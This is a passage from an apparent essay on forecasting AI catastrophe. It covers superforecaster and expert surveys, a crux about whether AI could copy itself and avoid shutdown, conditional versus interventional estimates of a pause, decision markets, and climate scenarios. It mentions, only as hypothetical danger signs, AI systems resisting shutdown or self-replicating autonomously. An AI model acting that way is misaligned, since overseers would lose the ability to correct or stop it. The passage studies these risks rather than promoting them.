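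Seven of the superforecasters also estimated the risk of extinction under all 16 combinations of four indicators. Their average estimate was 0.94% overall, 10.7 times that if all four indicators happened, and 0.3 times that if none did. They gave a 2.8% chance that experts would judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and that AI would also cause over a million deaths without an effective response. But they put the risk of extinction at 6.2% in that case, so it accounts for nearly a fifth of their total.

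The 0.94% is much higher than the 0.25% the superforecasters had given months earlier. Two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates, and the other five had not changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the change came from events in the meantime or from working through the scenarios. If it was the exercise, these two had not properly averaged over the scenarios in their original marginal estimates.

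### An indicator that two camps could agree on

If people disagree about catastrophe because they expect different things in the next few years, learning how the right indicator turns out should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants were 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 concerned people, all of them experts.

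The sceptics and the concerned participants read, debated and forecast for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Not all of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Their marginal estimates had included some chance of a weak public response, and that chance had fallen.

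The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. Many sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would change their views. The concerned group would be reassured if AI progressed for years without such a demonstration.

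Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement within pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The median pair disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, and they expected the answer to the METR question to narrow this gap to 21.5 points, a reduction of only about 5%.

This measure is hard to satisfy, because a question can change both forecasters' estimates a lot without reducing their expected disagreement. Suppose a concerned forecaster would put the risk at 30% if METR found the abilities and 10% if it didn't, while a sceptic would say 3% and 1%. If both think the finding is 50% likely, their marginal estimates are 20% and 2%, a gap of 18 percentage points. The gap would grow to 27 points if METR found the abilities and shrink to 9 if it didn't. Either result would change both estimates by half, but the expected gap would still be 18 points.

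If two people give the condition the same probability, and one of them would see the higher risk whatever the answer, the expected gap between their estimates stays the same, because each person's conditional estimates must average to their own marginal estimate. The expected gap can shrink if they disagree about how likely the condition is, since the answer will then surprise one of them more than the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's method weights the two answers by a compromise between the pair's probabilities. The institute makes the related point that if two sides could expect a single question to settle much of a large disagreement, they would already disagree less.

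The small reduction still helps show where the two groups disagree. Fixing a near-term condition, such as what METR finds by 2030, would leave most of the disagreement in place, because the groups differ mainly about what happens later. They don't disagree much about whether powerful AI will arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If only such AI could cause the catastrophe, adding the condition that it arrives would hardly change either group's estimate. The risk would be roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, though these figures are only approximate because they are ratios of medians.

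The groups' forecasts were much closer for a longer period and a broader outcome. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or lead to very low human wellbeing within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how quickly AI will gain power after it becomes highly capable, and few indicators for 2030 could settle that question.

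The participants might also have missed better indicators, and they did not estimate how the ones they found were correlated. Several warning signs together could change a sceptic's forecast much more than any one of them, as they did for the superforecasters who considered four at once. Both groups thought it would be highly informative if their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would probably treat this as a sign of new evidence, though it could also reflect deference. Either way, this result doesn't identify what that evidence would be.

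### Starting from four possible worlds

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute organised a two-day workshop that began with whole scenarios instead of single indicators. The institute, a non-profit, had just called for a six-month pause in the development of the most advanced AI. About 20 people took part, including AI experts, policy experts and professional forecasters.

The organisers described four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced, how many actors led its development, and whether laboratories and countries cooperated or competed. Experts then listed and ranked the developments that could lead to each world. The organisers wrote forecasting questions about US government policies and agreements between laboratories that might be relevant to the twenty or so most important developments.

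For one question, forecasters estimated the probability that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, meaning that each had trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the first transformative AI. The median was 51% with certain hardware policies and 68% without them. That 17-point difference is large for a policy, but on average only five or six people forecast each question, so one person could have changed a median noticeably. Metaculus advised against treating the forecasts as fully authoritative. The number of leading actors is also only an indirect measure of the risk of catastrophe, since having fewer developers might lower the risk by reducing competition or raise it by concentrating power.

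The scenarios helped the participants decide what to ask, and even an unlikely scenario can do that. In one story, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, the scandal leads to a pause, and the United States persuades China to accept a treaty that bans the largest training runs. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable. A reader who found it convincing could easily give it too much weight in a marginal estimate, but the story is still a useful source of questions about export controls, monitoring of computer chips and treaties.

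### Checking that the answers are coherent

Organisers can check conditional forecasts for consistency long before they can check them for accuracy. The superforecasters and experts who rated the conditional-tree questions gave the probability of extinction, P(U), the probability of an indicator, P(c), and the probability of extinction if the indicator happened, P(U | c). The three must satisfy

P(c) × P(U | c) ≤ P(U) ≤ P(c) × P(U | c) + 1 − P(c).

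The left side is the joint probability that the indicator and extinction both happen, which can't exceed the overall probability of extinction. The right side assumes extinction is certain if the indicator doesn't happen. If someone gives an indicator a 20% chance and puts the risk at 10% if it happens, a marginal estimate below 2% would be incoherent. The upper limit is 82%, so for small risks this check mostly catches marginal estimates that are too low. If forecasters also estimate the risk without the indicator, the check is exact, because the marginal estimate has to equal the weighted average of the two conditional estimates.

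The survey software enforced the lower limit and prompted anyone who went below it to revise their answer. McCaslin and colleagues report that respondents, including superforecasters with strong records, "often initially struggled" to give coherent conditional answers. Their mistake is an example of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes the fallacy as a robust finding that applies to experts too, and notes that averaging several people's answers does not necessarily remove it.

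Language models make similar errors. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against the answers. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and one exists only if the probabilities are incoherent. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two non-overlapping ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, when the separate probabilities add up to only 78.33%.

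Even with the most coherent of the 15 models, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, someone betting against the forecasts could guarantee a profit of at least 0.1% of the stake in 48 of 100 cases. The profit rose when Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks jointly as well as each stock separately. Conditional forecasts also require joint and marginal probabilities to agree, so the result suggests that checking each answer on its own would miss many errors.

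### Does coherence mean accuracy?

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong, as in Andrews and Sarkar's example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. But better forecasters may also be more coherent, which would make coherence a useful early test for questions that won't resolve for decades.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasters built on 2024 language models on sets of related questions with known answers. In one check, the probability of one event multiplied by the probability of a second event given the first had to match the probability of both. Violations of this check had a correlation above 0.9 with the forecasters' Brier scores, while some other checks were almost uninformative.

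However, the correlation may only mean that more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's answers to make them more consistent, the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of consistency check, and the forecasts did not become more accurate. Survey software that makes tournament participants revise incoherent answers may likewise make their forecasts more consistent without improving their judgement.

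A newer method improves both accuracy and consistency. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a set of related forecasts and reconcile them. The model improved the Brier score of a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 by 9.3% and reduced inconsistencies by 82–90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. They also asked another language model to reconcile the forecasts without special training. It removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts 4% less accurate. The benefit seems to come from working out why two answers conflict rather than adjusting the numbers until they agree. The method covers opposites, sets of mutually exclusive outcomes and events that imply one another, but Yuan and colleagues did not test it on conditional questions.

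Neither study measures how accurate conditional forecasts are, and there is even less evidence for human forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "we do not know whether people are accurate when making conditional forecasts", and that there was little experimental evidence on how best to ask for them. They also noted that most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years, whereas their own questions cover 2030 to 2100.

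The researchers propose a test that doesn't require waiting until 2100. When the first indicators resolve in 2030, they could ask the same participants for their new probability of extinction and compare it with the one they had predicted for that outcome. Suppose someone said in 2023 that a warning sign would raise their estimate from 1% to 5%. If the sign appears and they still say 1%, the researchers would need to ask whether the conditional estimate poorly reflected the participant's beliefs or whether the participant has since learned something that offsets the sign. An answer of 5% would show only that the participant had predicted their own reaction correctly.

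## Does a conditional forecast say what an action would do?

A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead someone choosing an action. An official deciding whether to push for a pause in AI development needs the interventional estimate, P(C | do(pause)), which is the risk of catastrophe if a pause is imposed. The conditional forecast, P(C | pause), is the risk in the futures where a pause happens for whatever reason. The two differ when a confounder affects both whether the pause happens and whether the catastrophe does. A confounder can even make a measure that lowers the risk appear to raise it.

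### A pause that halves the risk

In an example with invented numbers, there is a 30% chance that visible danger signs, such as AI systems resisting shutdown, appear in the next few years. Governments agree on a pause with probability 60% if the signs appear and 10% if they don't. The signs also mean that AI is harder to control than people had hoped. If they appear, the risk of catastrophe is 20% with a pause and 40% without one. If they don't, it is 2% with a pause and 4% without one. The pause therefore halves the risk whether or not the signs appear.

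| | Probability of this case | Risk of catastrophe in this case | Probability of this case and a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, pause | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% | 20% | 3.60% |
| Signs, no pause | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% | 40% | 4.80% |
| No signs, pause | 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% | 2% | 0.14% |
| No signs, no pause | 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% | 4% | 2.52% |
| Total | 100% | | 11.06% |

The marginal estimate is the total in the last column, 11.1%. For the conditional estimates, divide the probability of a catastrophe in the relevant rows by the probability of those rows:

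P(C | pause) = (3.60 + 0.14) / (18 + 7) = 3.74 / 25 = 15.0%

P(C | no pause) = (4.80 + 2.52) / (12 + 63) = 7.32 / 75 = 9.8%

The risk is 50% higher in the futures with a pause, but these figures don't show that a pause raises the risk. Danger signs appear in 72% of the futures with a pause (18 out of 25) and 16% of the futures without one (12 out of 75), so the comparison is mostly between dangerous worlds that pause and safer worlds that don't.

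If someone brings the pause about regardless of the signs, the pause no longer tells us anything about them, and their probability stays at 30%:

P(C | do(pause)) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.060 + 0.014 = 7.4%

P(C | do(no pause)) = 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.120 + 0.028 = 14.8%

The first figure is half the second, as it should be. The general rule is the adjustment formula. If s stands for the possible states of the confounder, then

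P(C | do(B)) = Σₛ P(C | B, s) P(s),

whereas the ordinary conditional probability is

P(C | B) = Σₛ P(C | B, s) P(s | B).

The interventional and conditional estimates differ only in how they weight each state. The interventional estimate uses the state's overall probability, and the conditional estimate uses its probability given B.

Both pairs of figures are correct, but they are useful to different people. An investor who hears only that governments have agreed on a pause should raise her estimate from 11.1% to 15.0%, because the news suggests that danger signs have appeared. An official who could bring about or block a pause should compare 7.4% with 14.8%. If the official already knows whether danger signs have appeared, the comparison is 20% with 40% if they have, and 2% with 4% if they have not. The conditional and interventional estimates then agree, because the only confounder is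 known.

The formula works only if s covers every confounder and leaves out anything the pause affects. Adjusting for the speed of AI progress after the pause, for example, would remove part of the effect the official wants to know. Every combination of s with pausing or not pausing must also be possible. If governments never paused without danger signs, P(C | pause, no signs) would be undefined, and the official would need another basis for estimating what such a pause would do. Even if governments paused 10% of the time when there were no signs, those pauses might be unusual, with strong public support that an imposed pause would lack.

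### "Magically changing"

Scott Alexander makes this distinction explicitly in *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026. He estimates that if the United States decided today that it wanted a pause and approached China, there would be a 15% chance of the negotiations ending in a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. He acknowledges that the Trump administration is very unlikely to try. The 15% is an interventional estimate because he imagines the administration's attitude "magically changing" instead of conditioning on the worlds full of warning shots in which it really would change. An AI disaster that changed minds in Washington would probably change some in Beijing too, so the conditional estimate should be higher.

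Alexander also gives about a 40% chance that the two countries will agree on such a pause before AI passes the point of no return. They can't agree unless the United States wants a pause, so the chance that they agree, given that it wants one at some point, must be at least 40%. The 40% is higher than the 15% partly because it allows for later administrations and repeated attempts. An activist who quoted the 40% as the chance that talks would succeed if they began today would overstate Alexander's 15% estimate by a factor of 2.7.

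Alexander's p(doom) was 20% before he considered a pause realistic. If a pause removed all the risk, a 40% chance of one would reduce this to 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. Alexander leaves it at 20%, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger, which doesn't lower p(doom). He also thinks that long timelines and warning shots make both a pause and successful alignment more likely, so pauses tend to happen in worlds that were safer anyway. This confounder works in the opposite direction to the one in the invented example.

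For example, suppose slow and fast AI progress are equally likely, and the risk is 10% if progress is slow and 30% if it is fast, with or without a pause. Governments pause with probability 60% if progress is slow and 20% if it is fast. The overall chance of a pause is then 40% and the marginal risk is 20%, the same as Alexander's figures. The risk conditional on a pause is (0.30 × 10% + 0.10 × 30%) / 0.40, or 15%. Conditional on no pause, it is (0.20 × 10% + 0.40 × 30%) / 0.60, or 23.3%. A pause appears to cut the risk by more than a third, though in this example it has no effect on the risk. Alexander's estimate of the risk without a pause is "a few points above 20%", which he rounds to 20%.

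Warnings can bias a conditional estimate in either direction. They may be evidence that AI is dangerous, which makes pauses look harmful, or they may prompt people to work harder on safety, which makes pauses look better than they are. A reader therefore can't correct the estimate by always adding or subtracting a few points.

### Decision markets

People worked out much of this problem while arguing about decision markets. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed running such a market for each option in a decision and using the prices as advice. A company could have one market on its share price if it fires its chief executive and another on the price if it doesn't. Once the board decides, the organiser refunds all bets in the market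 for the option the board rejected. Hanson calls the use of this method in government "futarchy".

Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, warns of "decision selection bias". If traders think the people deciding will use information the traders lack, prices may contradict what the traders know. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $100 if the chief executive stays. If the board fires her, they will be worth either $120 or $70, which traders consider equally likely. On the traders' information, firing her would reduce the price to $95 on average. But if the board knows which price would result, and will fire her only if the shares would rise, they are worth $120 in every case where she goes. Traders will therefore bid $120 in the market on firing her, and comparing the prices in the two markets would seem to favor firing her. The dollar figures are invented, but Hanson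 uses the same kind of case. He describes the problem as apparently uncommon.

Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, showed that nobody needs to have secret information. In this example, Americans set up a market before the 2016 election to find out whether electing Hillary Clinton rather than Jeb Bush would affect the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and everybody knows this:

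| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong Un stays in power | 2 states, attack in 1 | 2 states, attack in 1 |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |

In each of the seven states, whether an attack happens does not depend on who wins. An attack happens in two of them, so the interventional risk is 2/7 for either candidate. But the risk conditional on a Clinton victory is 1/3, and conditional on a Bush victory it is 1/4. The market prices would reflect these conditional probabilities, and voters who relied on them would choose Bush without reducing the risk. Philosophers would say these voters were following evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects, would treat the candidates as equal.

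Several commenters found the example contrived. One pointed out that the bias would disappear if people knew before the election whether Kim had fallen, because the risk would then be 1/2 under either candidate if he was still in power and zero under either if he wasn't. Anders_H replied that the bias arises when the confounder becomes known after people trade but before anyone decides. This is normal for forecasts about a future AI policy, since an expert who estimates today what would happen after a pause in 2029 can't know what governments will learn in the meantime.

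*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) compares conditional markets to observational studies in medicine, which can find that two things go together without showing that one causes the other. Traders on a play-money site gave an 18% chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine, and their prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought a no-fly zone probably would have raised the risk, since NATO and Russian aircraft might have clashed. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and such leaders might have gone on to send tanks. The 3.3-fold difference therefore combines the effect of the no-fly zone with what the decision to declare one would reveal about NATO's leaders.

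The same doubt applies to the 2023 Metaculus workshop's forecasts with and without certain hardware policies, because a government that adopts such policies may be one that would also have restricted AI developers in other ways.

### The coin market

In 2025, Dynomight published a thought experiment to show that the problem would remain even if the market made the decision itself, a solution Hanson's supporters could propose. Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, turned the thought experiment into a real market.

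Traders could buy contracts on two coins, each paying $1 if its coin landed heads. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B would always land the same way, with a 59% chance that this was heads. The organiser would reveal which way coin B landed 24 hours before trading closed, then flip whichever coin had the higher price and refund the bets on the other. Coin A was slightly more likely to land heads, so a trader who cared only about the effect of flipping each coin should have valued coin A slightly more.

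However, traders pushed coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the site's newsletter. They had good reason to. If coin B turned out always to land heads, its price would rise, the organiser would flip it, and its holders would get $1. If it always landed tails, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. A trader who pays x breaks even when

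x = 0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × x,

which gives x = $1. The refund makes the bad outcome free, so in an ideal market the price of coin B before the announcement would be close to $1. A price of 90 cents is about right if traders saw a 14% chance that the market would somehow choose the wrong coin.

*Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (Hanson, 2025) quotes Dynomight acknowledging that the prices did reflect causation by the time the market closed. The announcement had settled which coin was better by then, so only the earlier prices were misleading and the market could still choose correctly. Dynomight therefore designed a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, trading ends at once and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. If it is 2, the organiser reveals coin B's nature. Otherwise nothing happens.

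The end of trading and the announcement are equally likely to come first. If traders expect coin B to stay ahead until the announcement, a contract on it is worth

x = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41x),

which gives x = 74 cents. Coin A is worth 60 cents. If trading ended before the announcement, the organiser would flip coin B, even though everyone knew coin A was more likely to land heads.

Hanson agrees that prices would be badly biased in both versions and that using them naively would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes using prices from just before the decision. If the date is uncertain, the organiser can hold a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option alongside coin A and coin B.

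The Manifold newsletter objects that the coin market is artificial, because traders know the exact odds and the organiser scheduled an announcement shortly before the decision. It compares the result to gerrymandering, a serious abuse of elections that few people would call a fundamental flaw in democracy. Real decisions don't come with exact odds, but new information wouldn't be unusual before a decision to pause AI development, since years of news could come between the forecast and the pause.

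The newsletter describes a second experiment, in which traders used decision markets to choose moves in rock paper scissors and beat a single opponent 4–3. Random moves would win such a match half the time, so the result is hardly evidence either way.

Some circumstantial evidence comes from Ford, which in the mid-2000s ran internal markets on whether customers would like possible car features, conditional on Ford testing those features in market research. *Futarchy is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* (2026) quotes a study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, which found that features with low and middling prices did much worse than their prices implied. The 2026 post suggests selection bias as the likely cause. A trader who thinks an in-car vacuum cleaner is a silly idea may reason that if Ford bothers to test it, the company must know something in its favour. But Ford also told the researchers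 that some features were never shown to customers, and that it might have refunded those bets rather than settled them at zero, so the apparent optimism could be partly an error in the records.

### When the forecast affects the choice

If a conditional question is scored only when its condition occurs, forecasters have reason to answer honestly, provided that their answers don't affect whether the condition occurs. In a decision market, the answers are meant to affect whether it occurs.

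*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever forecasters think is more likely to be profitable. The current forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to forecast agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast, but it scores only the forecasts for the option it chooses.

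If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the expert instead corrects the solar forecast to 1/3 and falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert's expected score is then 2/9 under the quadratic rule, which is closely related to the Brier score, and the company has a 33% chance of profit instead of 40%.

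This problem is separate from confounding, because it would arise even if every expert knew the exact effect of each investment. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no rule that always picks a definite option based on the forecasts can give a single expert a strict incentive to be honest. Chen and colleagues extended the result to markets, proving that a market gives each forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. This is because forecasters gain nothing from being accurate about an option that the decision-maker will never test.

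If every option has some chance of being chosen, the decision-maker can restore the incentive by dividing each score by the probability of the option chosen. Suppose the company picks the favourite 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time. It then multiplies scores for the other option by 100, which offsets the 1% chance that they count, so each forecaster's expected score is the same as if the company tested both options. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

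Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a version of a decision market in which people trade contracts instead of reporting probabilities. The expected payoff is the same, but actual payoffs can vary more or less widely.

The decision-maker can make the probability of the unlikely option as small as they like, but not zero. A company that follows this rule will occasionally choose the option that everyone considers worse. Chen and colleagues also show that a decision-maker can avoid randomising by asking a single expert only for a recommendation and paying the expert suitably. An official would then learn which option the expert prefers, but not how much the choice affects the risk.

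### What the proposed remedies would fix

If the market makes the choice, outside influences such as a minister's temperament no longer affect it. Anders_H thought an absolute commitment to follow the market would work in theory, though it allows a government to pursue only one measure of success. The coin market shows that the commitment isn't enough if traders expect to learn more before the decision.

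The 2026 post argues that a decision-making market can also create its own confounders. A giant bronze bull in Times Square, for example, might cost half a billion dollars and do slight harm overall. If traders believe that the market approves such extravagant projects only when the economy is strong, they will pay more for contracts conditional on approval, and the market will approve the statue. Conversely, the market might reject a useful bailout because traders regard its approval as a sign of crisis. Similarly, if traders took approval of a pause in AI development to mean that other traders knew of serious danger, the market could reject a pause that would halve the risk. The post shows that such beliefs can sustain themselves, but its claim that they would be the normal result is speculative.

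Hanson's other early remedy, letting insiders trade, addresses information that decision-makers already have. Board members who know that the shares would fall to $70 could bet on it, and the price would reflect what they know. Officials with classified evidence about AI could in principle do the same, though governments have obvious reasons to forbid it. Insider trading doesn't help with danger signs that nobody has seen yet. For those, Hanson relies on asking for estimates just before the decision, but a government that wants to prepare a pause needs them years earlier.

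Randomising the decision deals with every confounder, including ones nobody has thought of, but only if bets count solely when the decision is random. Suppose a coin flip decides 5% of the time whether to pause, and all bets count. In the first invented example, the chance of a pause becomes 59.5% with danger signs and 12% without them. The conditional risks move only to 14.2% with a pause and 9.9% without, so the pause still looks harmful. Dynomight suggests a better scheme, in which the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses freely. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin flip decides. Traders then care only about the cases the coin decides, and their estimates would be the correct 7.4% with a pause and 14.8% without.

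*Futarchy is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* points out that this scheme makes manipulation cheap. Suppose bets count 1% of the time, and otherwise officials give a contract to the company with the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor that inflates its own price wins the contract 79.2% of the time and loses its bets only 0.5% of the time, so it could lose about 158 times the contract's value on those bets and still break even. The weighting that Chen and colleagues propose would remove this advantage by making the losses 200 times larger when they do count, but traders would have to be able to pay them. Chen and colleagues also describe a payment rule that can both reveal causal effects and let officials act on them, at least for forecasters who have no stake in the decision and don't plan beyond their current forecast, so the post goes too far when it concludes that no such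 rule can exist.

Nobody can apply any of this to a global pause. Several governments would have to agree to it, and randomizing the decision in Washington can't make China stop training models. The method also needs many similar decisions so that some of the bets eventually count, but the world may make this decision only once. As Anders_H noted about national policies in general, one-off events are hard to test in a trial.

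Randomising would also add an unacceptable risk. In a passage quoted by the commenter vin, Hanson suggests a less drastic version, which is to reject about 5% of the changes that the system would otherwise adopt. In the first example, if danger signs had appeared, refusing one pause in 20 would raise the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 × 20 percentage points, or one percentage point. No government that believed the estimates would accept that for the sake of better forecasts.

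Sometimes chance largely decides whether an action is taken. Hanson has proposed election markets that count only if the vote is nearly tied, when the result is close to a coin flip. A forecaster could similarly ask about a pause treaty that passes or fails in a legislature by one or two votes. But Dynomight warns that the closeness of a result can itself have effects. A treaty that barely passed, for example, might be weaker or shorter-lived than one with broad support.

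For a pause, the most practical remedy is to ask forecasters about the confounder too. In the first example, they would estimate the chance of danger signs and the risk in each of the four rows of the table, and the organisers would apply the adjustment formula. This quickly becomes unwieldy as confounders are added. Ten yes-or-no confounders have 1,024 combinations and so require 2,048 conditional forecasts, although one commenter on the 2015 post replied that far fewer are necessary if most of the factors don't affect one another. Forecasters may also disagree about what the confounders are, or change their minds before the question resolves. Asking about a few is feasible; the conditional-tree study asked about four indicators.

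Organisers can also ask for the interventional estimate directly, by telling forecasters to imagine that a government pauses for no reason connected with the state of AI. Alexander did this for the negotiations with China. This method avoids the long list of questions, but each forecaster has to make the adjustment in their head, and nobody can check the answer unless a government does pause for unconnected reasons.

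## How does climate science decide what to fix?

Climate scientists have argued for 25 years about how to separate what people choose from how the climate responds. The temperature in 2100 depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit and how strongly the climate reacts. Researchers usually fix emissions with a scenario, without assigning it a probability, and then average over the climate's possible reactions within it. Their published warming estimates are therefore conditional on the scenario's emissions.

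### Fixed emissions, uncertain climate

The newest scenarios belong to CMIP7, the seventh phase of a project in which climate modelling groups worldwide run the same simulations and compare the results. They will feed into the next assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven scenarios, each a path for greenhouse gas emissions and land use up to 2100. The team released the emissions data on 1 September 2026.

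The large climate models had only just started their runs, so *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) used 841 versions of a much simpler model called FaIR. The versions differ in, among other things, how much warming eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The median is 3°C, and 90% of the versions fall between 2°C and 5.1°C, in line with the IPCC's assessment. As a group, they also match the record of past warming. Within a scenario, all the versions receive the same emissions, so the spread of their results reflects only uncertainty about the climate.

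| Scenario | What people do | Warming by 2100, median (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | As High until mid-century, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Emissions fall fast enough to stay likely below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
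| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then large-scale removal of CO₂ | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Emissions fall about as fast as anyone thinks feasible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The medians for Medium and High differ by only 0.4°C, while the range within Medium alone covers 1.7°C. So someone who knew exactly which policies governments would follow for the rest of the century would still be very unsure how hot it will get.

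This table doesn't give the overall chance of severe warming, because that also depends on which path people take. Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 at about 25% under Medium and 60% under High. Suppose it averages 2% across the other five scenarios (an invented figure). A reader who gives High a weight of 10% and Medium 40% gets a marginal estimate of 17%, while a reader who gives High 30% and Medium 50% gets 31%. Both accept the same climate science, and the scenario designers have deliberately said nothing that would settle whose weights are right.

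### The other things a scenario fixes

The CMIP7 runs fix several conditions besides emissions, including volcanic dust. Eruptions cool the planet for a year or two, and nobody can predict them, so the modellers raise volcanic dust gradually to its 1850–2021 average by 2033 and hold it there. Real eruptions will be less regular, but an average is good enough for comparing one emissions path with another.

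The boundary between what modellers fix and what they average over can also move. In earlier phases, every model received the same concentrations of carbon dioxide in the air. That skipped a step, because forests and oceans absorb part of what people emit, and nobody knows exactly how much they will absorb in a hotter world. CMIP7 asks models that can simulate this carbon cycle to start from emissions and work out the concentrations themselves. Hausfather calls this a significant improvement. It may also widen the published ranges of warming even if nobody has become less sure of anything, simply because an uncertainty that used to sit among the fixed conditions now counts as part of the answer. (The change covers carbon dioxide only. Methane, nitrous oxide and some other gases still come as fixed concentrations.)

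The strangest fixed condition is that harvests, economic growth and energy use in all seven scenarios develop as if warming had no effect on them. Van Vuuren and colleagues have good reason to leave out climate damage. Other researchers will use the climate results to estimate it, and they would count it twice if the scenarios already included some. The economic models also cover only some kinds of damage. High therefore describes only the emissions side of a world 3.3°C hotter, and other people have to add damage such as floods and failed harvests.

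Medium has a fairly strict written rule for policy. It includes only measures that governments were officially implementing in 2025, and excludes pledges and net-zero targets with no policy behind them. It assumes that existing measures continue and no new ones are added. In the AI Delphi study, each expert had to decide which policies counted as "business as usual".

Even so, Van Vuuren and colleagues say that Medium is not a "most likely" scenario. Hausfather expects governments to keep strengthening their policies, as they have for two decades, but acknowledges that they may weaken them instead. Frozen policy is a useful benchmark for comparing new measures, though it would be surprising if policy stayed frozen for 75 years.

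### Whose decision is it?

Governments, unlike volcanoes and forests, can respond to climate reports, and a scenario meant to help a government choose its emissions policy already includes an emissions policy. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, handles this problem according to who will use the scenario. If the user has no influence over a decision, analysts can treat it as an uncertainty, like an unpredictable natural event. If the decision is the user's own, analysts should specify each option separately and work out its consequences under every scenario.

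An engineer designing a sea wall can't affect global emissions, so she needs the range people will plausibly produce after any cuts governments are likely to make. She might reasonably ignore the highest emissions path if she thinks decades of worsening damage would force governments to act. Officials negotiating an emissions treaty can't ignore it. If they exclude the high paths because governments will surely act, they can't then conclude from the milder paths that there is no need to act, because those paths assume that governments will.

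National governments fall in between. They choose their own policy but can only influence what other countries and their own successors do. The report suggests they may need one kind of scenario for negotiations, which treats other countries' policies as choices, and another for decisions at home, which treats them as uncertainties.

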